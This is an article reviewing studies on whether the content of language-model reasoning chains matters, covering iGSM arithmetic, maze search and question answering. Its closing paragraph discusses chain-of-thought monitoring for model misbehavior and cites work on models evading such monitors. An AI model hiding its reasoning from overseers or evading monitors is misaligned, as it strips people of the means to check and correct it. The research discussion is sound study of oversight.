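| From unrelated problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

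The models trained on scrambled or unrelated chains never produced a valid chain. The baselines for their accuracy are about 15%, which a model would score by always answering 0, and 87.6%, which the model with no chain scored on problems of familiar difficulty.

By the second baseline, the unrelated chains did not help at all. When asked how many bones a shark has, one model wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the right answer, 11. It could still answer correctly because the problem was easy. Nearly half the familiar problems needed four operations or fewer, and the model answered almost all of those correctly. At ten operations its accuracy was 37%, and beyond the training range it was close to the score for always answering 0. The 82% therefore shows that a model can answer easy questions despite writing unrelated steps, but not that those steps help it answer.

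Scrambled chains still helped, since with 30% of sentences scrambled, the model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the one without a chain. Even the scrambled part can contain usable results. In one problem about supermarkets, the model wrote an unreadable block of tokens, then took the values 13 and 22 from it. Both values were correct, and so were the readable steps that followed.

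With 10% scrambling, no chains counted as valid, though many of their later steps may have been sound. Because the researchers scrambled whole sentences, about 21% of the tokens were out of order, but the other 79% still formed ordinary steps. Every chain had an unreadable beginning, and the program rejects a whole chain if it cannot parse one part.

### Whether short chains show planning

Models trained on iGSM rarely compute anything that the question doesn't need. Ye and colleagues took this as evidence that the models plan which quantities to work out. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training chains had no unneeded steps either. When they trained a model on chains that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its chains for 15-operation problems were free of unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the standard model.

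They also noticed that the answer to every training question is the last quantity in the order of dependencies. A model that always worked towards that quantity would appear to be choosing its steps. To distinguish this from real choice, they changed the question and kept the rest of the problem the same. For example, if the Salt Marsh question were about a manatee's salivary glands, steps 4 and 5 would be unnecessary.

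For problems generated with 20 operations, this change raised the share of correct answers with unneeded steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version of iGSM with more irrelevant facts, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the unneeded steps were part of the solution to the original question. The paper concludes that a chain without unneeded steps is not evidence of planning. The model does seem to tend to work towards the end, but over 90% of its correct solutions to the new questions had no unneeded steps. It had never seen such questions in training, so it must have learned something about which quantities are needed to answer a question.

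### Searching mazes

An earlier study, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. The training chains recorded a search by A*, a standard algorithm. For each cell it can reach, A* adds the distance traveled so far to an estimate of the distance left, then explores the cell with the lowest total. The chain lists each cell that the search adds to its list of candidates and each cell that it explores. A program checks a chain by replaying the search, and rejects the chain if, for example, the model explores a wall or a cell that was never on the list of candidates.

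One pair of models trained on mazes without loops, and another on grids with randomly placed walls. The table shows each pair's results on new mazes of the type it trained on.

| Mazes | Training chains | Correct paths | Valid chains among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | |
| Without loops | Search of the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Search of another maze | 83.3% | 0% |
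| Random walls | Search of the same maze | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Search of another maze | 89.1% | 0% |

Chains about the wrong maze worked as well as, or much better than, chains about the right one. In mazes without loops, chains about the wrong maze also worked far better than no chain, which was not true of faulty chains in iGSM.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a new type of maze changes the layout within the same grid, while a harder iGSM problem needs a longer series of calculations that each depend on the last. They cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens helped a model with a task that it could split into parallel parts, but did not replace a real chain when each step depended on the one before. So writing more tokens may help with some tasks, whatever the tokens mean.

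Validity also fell on harder mazes. One model was trained on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. For searches within that range, 87.9% of its correct paths came with valid chains, compared with 51.8% for searches of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

Valmeekam and colleagues then gave the models reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths and ignored the chains. The two models trained on matching searches responded differently:

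| Model | Correct paths before | Correct paths after | Valid chains before | Valid chains after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Random walls | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |

The last two columns again count only correct paths. For the random-wall model, the share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid chain fell from about 46% to 39%, so the model must have stopped writing valid chains for some mazes it could already solve. Solving harder mazes therefore does not fully explain the fall in validity. The other model's chains stayed valid, so rewarding only the answers does not always make chains less valid.

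The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much larger model already pretrained on ordinary text, on mazes without loops. They describe the results as largely consistent with their other results, but the Qwen3-8B results favor valid chains more than their description suggests.

| Test mazes | Paths only | Matching chains | Chains from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
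| Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Cave-like, with loops | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

Training on chains from other mazes gave slightly worse results than training without chains on the first two types of maze, and much worse results on the third. Training on matching chains helped a great deal with long corridors, where every correct path came with a valid chain, compared with only about a third of correct paths in the caves. Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before, which would explain why it did so well without chains.

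### Wrong facts in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about short texts. Each training chain named the type of question and quoted the facts needed to answer it. For a question about where Morus Hasratyan worked while also employed at Haigazian University, a correct chain quotes the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect chain gives the wrong type of question and quotes a different job, but the answer that follows is still the museum.

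| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct chains | Incorrect chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (events at the same time) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (simple deductions) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

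Models trained on correct chains scored higher than those trained on incorrect ones in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three. On CoTemp, where incorrect chains had given the best results, a larger Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 82.9% when trained without chains, 82.0% with correct chains and 79.3% with incorrect ones.

These chains were also wrong less often than intended. After training on incorrect chains, the two small models still quoted the right fact for 57% and 74% of CoTemp questions. The paper concludes that chain accuracy and answer accuracy are independent for models trained this way, because a statistical test found no significant link. But the test could have missed a real link, and one of the two results was not far from significance (2.93, with a threshold of 3.84).

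The study also asked 100 people to rate chains. Chains that are useful for training a model may not help people check its work. DeepSeek-R1's chains were the best training material for all but one of the models tested, but readers found them the hardest to follow. Readers also rated how well the reasoning helped them understand the answer, giving DeepSeek-R1's chains 3.3 out of 5 and the short correct chains 4.9.

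### The case against calling chains thoughts

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University co-authored all three studies, so they are not independent evidence. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), he and eight co-authors argue that the usual names for chains are misleading. They prefer "intermediate tokens" and give several reasons besides the experiments above.

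A chain can resemble human thought without working like it. DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" in the chains of its R1 model. A person who says "aha" has usually just realized something, but a model may write the word because people write it in similar places. Kambhampati and colleagues see no evidence that a change corresponding to a realization occurs inside the model when it writes "aha".

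Chain length is also a poor measure of effort. One of the maze models was tested on 100 grids with open space around the start and goal, which are trivial for A* to solve. The model solved five, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

Calling a chain "thinking" may lead people to trust it too much. The paper cites a study by Palod and colleagues in which people saw answers they could not check themselves. Those who also saw the chain or a summary of it were more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. Persuasive chains also mislead weak language model judges in this way.

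Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating a chain as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, a useful addition PA is any text for which:

chance of solving T given T and PA > chance of solving T given T alone

This definition does not require PA to make sense to a reader. They therefore recommend optimizing chains only for accurate answers, even if this makes the chains unreadable, and checking the solution separately to decide whether to trust it.

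The position does not cover commands that a model sends to other software, because those must mean something outside the model. The paper accepts that some chains can be read as reasoning, but says that this may be a coincidence that comes from imitating human text.

### Replies

One reply is that an invalid chain can still carry useful computation, as the scrambled iGSM chains did. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, acknowledge this themselves. They write that an invalid chain does not rule out useful reasoning, and that their conclusions are narrower than "chain-of-thought does not matter". Similarly, we don't conclude that people weren't thinking when they reach a right answer by a bad argument.

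The results on harder iGSM problems also suggest that the content of chains matters. On problems with 20 operations, the model trained on valid chains scored 83.3% and the one trained on unrelated chains scored 16.5%. If chains worked only as extra text, the difference should have been much smaller. The maze results suggest that content does not matter for some tasks, so its importance depends on the task.

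*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts that a chain is an important part of the process that produces the answer, and that people can sometimes read it as logical steps to that answer. But it denies that the chain faithfully explains the model's computation. On this view, researchers still need to explain what the tokens do.

Another objection is that the models are tiny and the tasks synthetic. Puduppully and colleagues agree that their results do not extend directly to the most capable models. Human experts have also found faulty steps behind right answers in much larger models, but the evidence that larger models can learn from faulty chains is more mixed.

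Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, collected 48,000 solutions to mathematics problems and separated those with right answers from those with wrong ones. They trained Qwen and Llama models, including some with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on one group or the other. Models trained only on solutions with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of models trained on solutions with right answers. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written chains with wrong answers can even be better training material than correct chains written by people. But Yu and colleagues sorted the solutions by their final answers, not their steps, so a solution with a wrong answer may be sound apart from one slip. Such a solution is much closer to a valid chain than a search of the wrong maze is.

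In November, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested more deliberate errors on the billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B. They altered GSM8K solutions in realistic ways, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and usually carried the error through to the end. In some versions, they changed only the chain or only the answer. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

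The model solved 43.6% of problems after training on sound solutions and an average of 13.8% after training on only faulty ones. Reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers then raised both figures to about 60%. The model did best after reinforcement learning, solving 69.3%, when it had first trained on just eight simple additions, all with wrong sums such as 655 + 115 = 26. Without any prior examples, it solved only 35.0% after reinforcement learning.

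Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a solution from the examples and learns to solve problems through reinforcement learning. The content of the examples mattered a great deal before reinforcement learning but hardly at all afterwards. But they scored only answers, and the model may also have learned to write valid chains during reinforcement learning. If it did, its success would not show that validity is unimportant.

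The dispute matters in practice because developers monitor chains for signs of misbehavior. Kambhampati and colleagues call it unwise to depend on this monitoring in safety-critical work. Puduppully and colleagues accept that it can remain useful even when chains are imperfect. They cite Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggled to evade a monitor when they needed a chain to do the task. But they add that a model may need its chain and still write an invalid one. None of the iGSM or maze experiments tested a monitor, and someone looking for a plan to cheat does not need every step of the chain to be valid.
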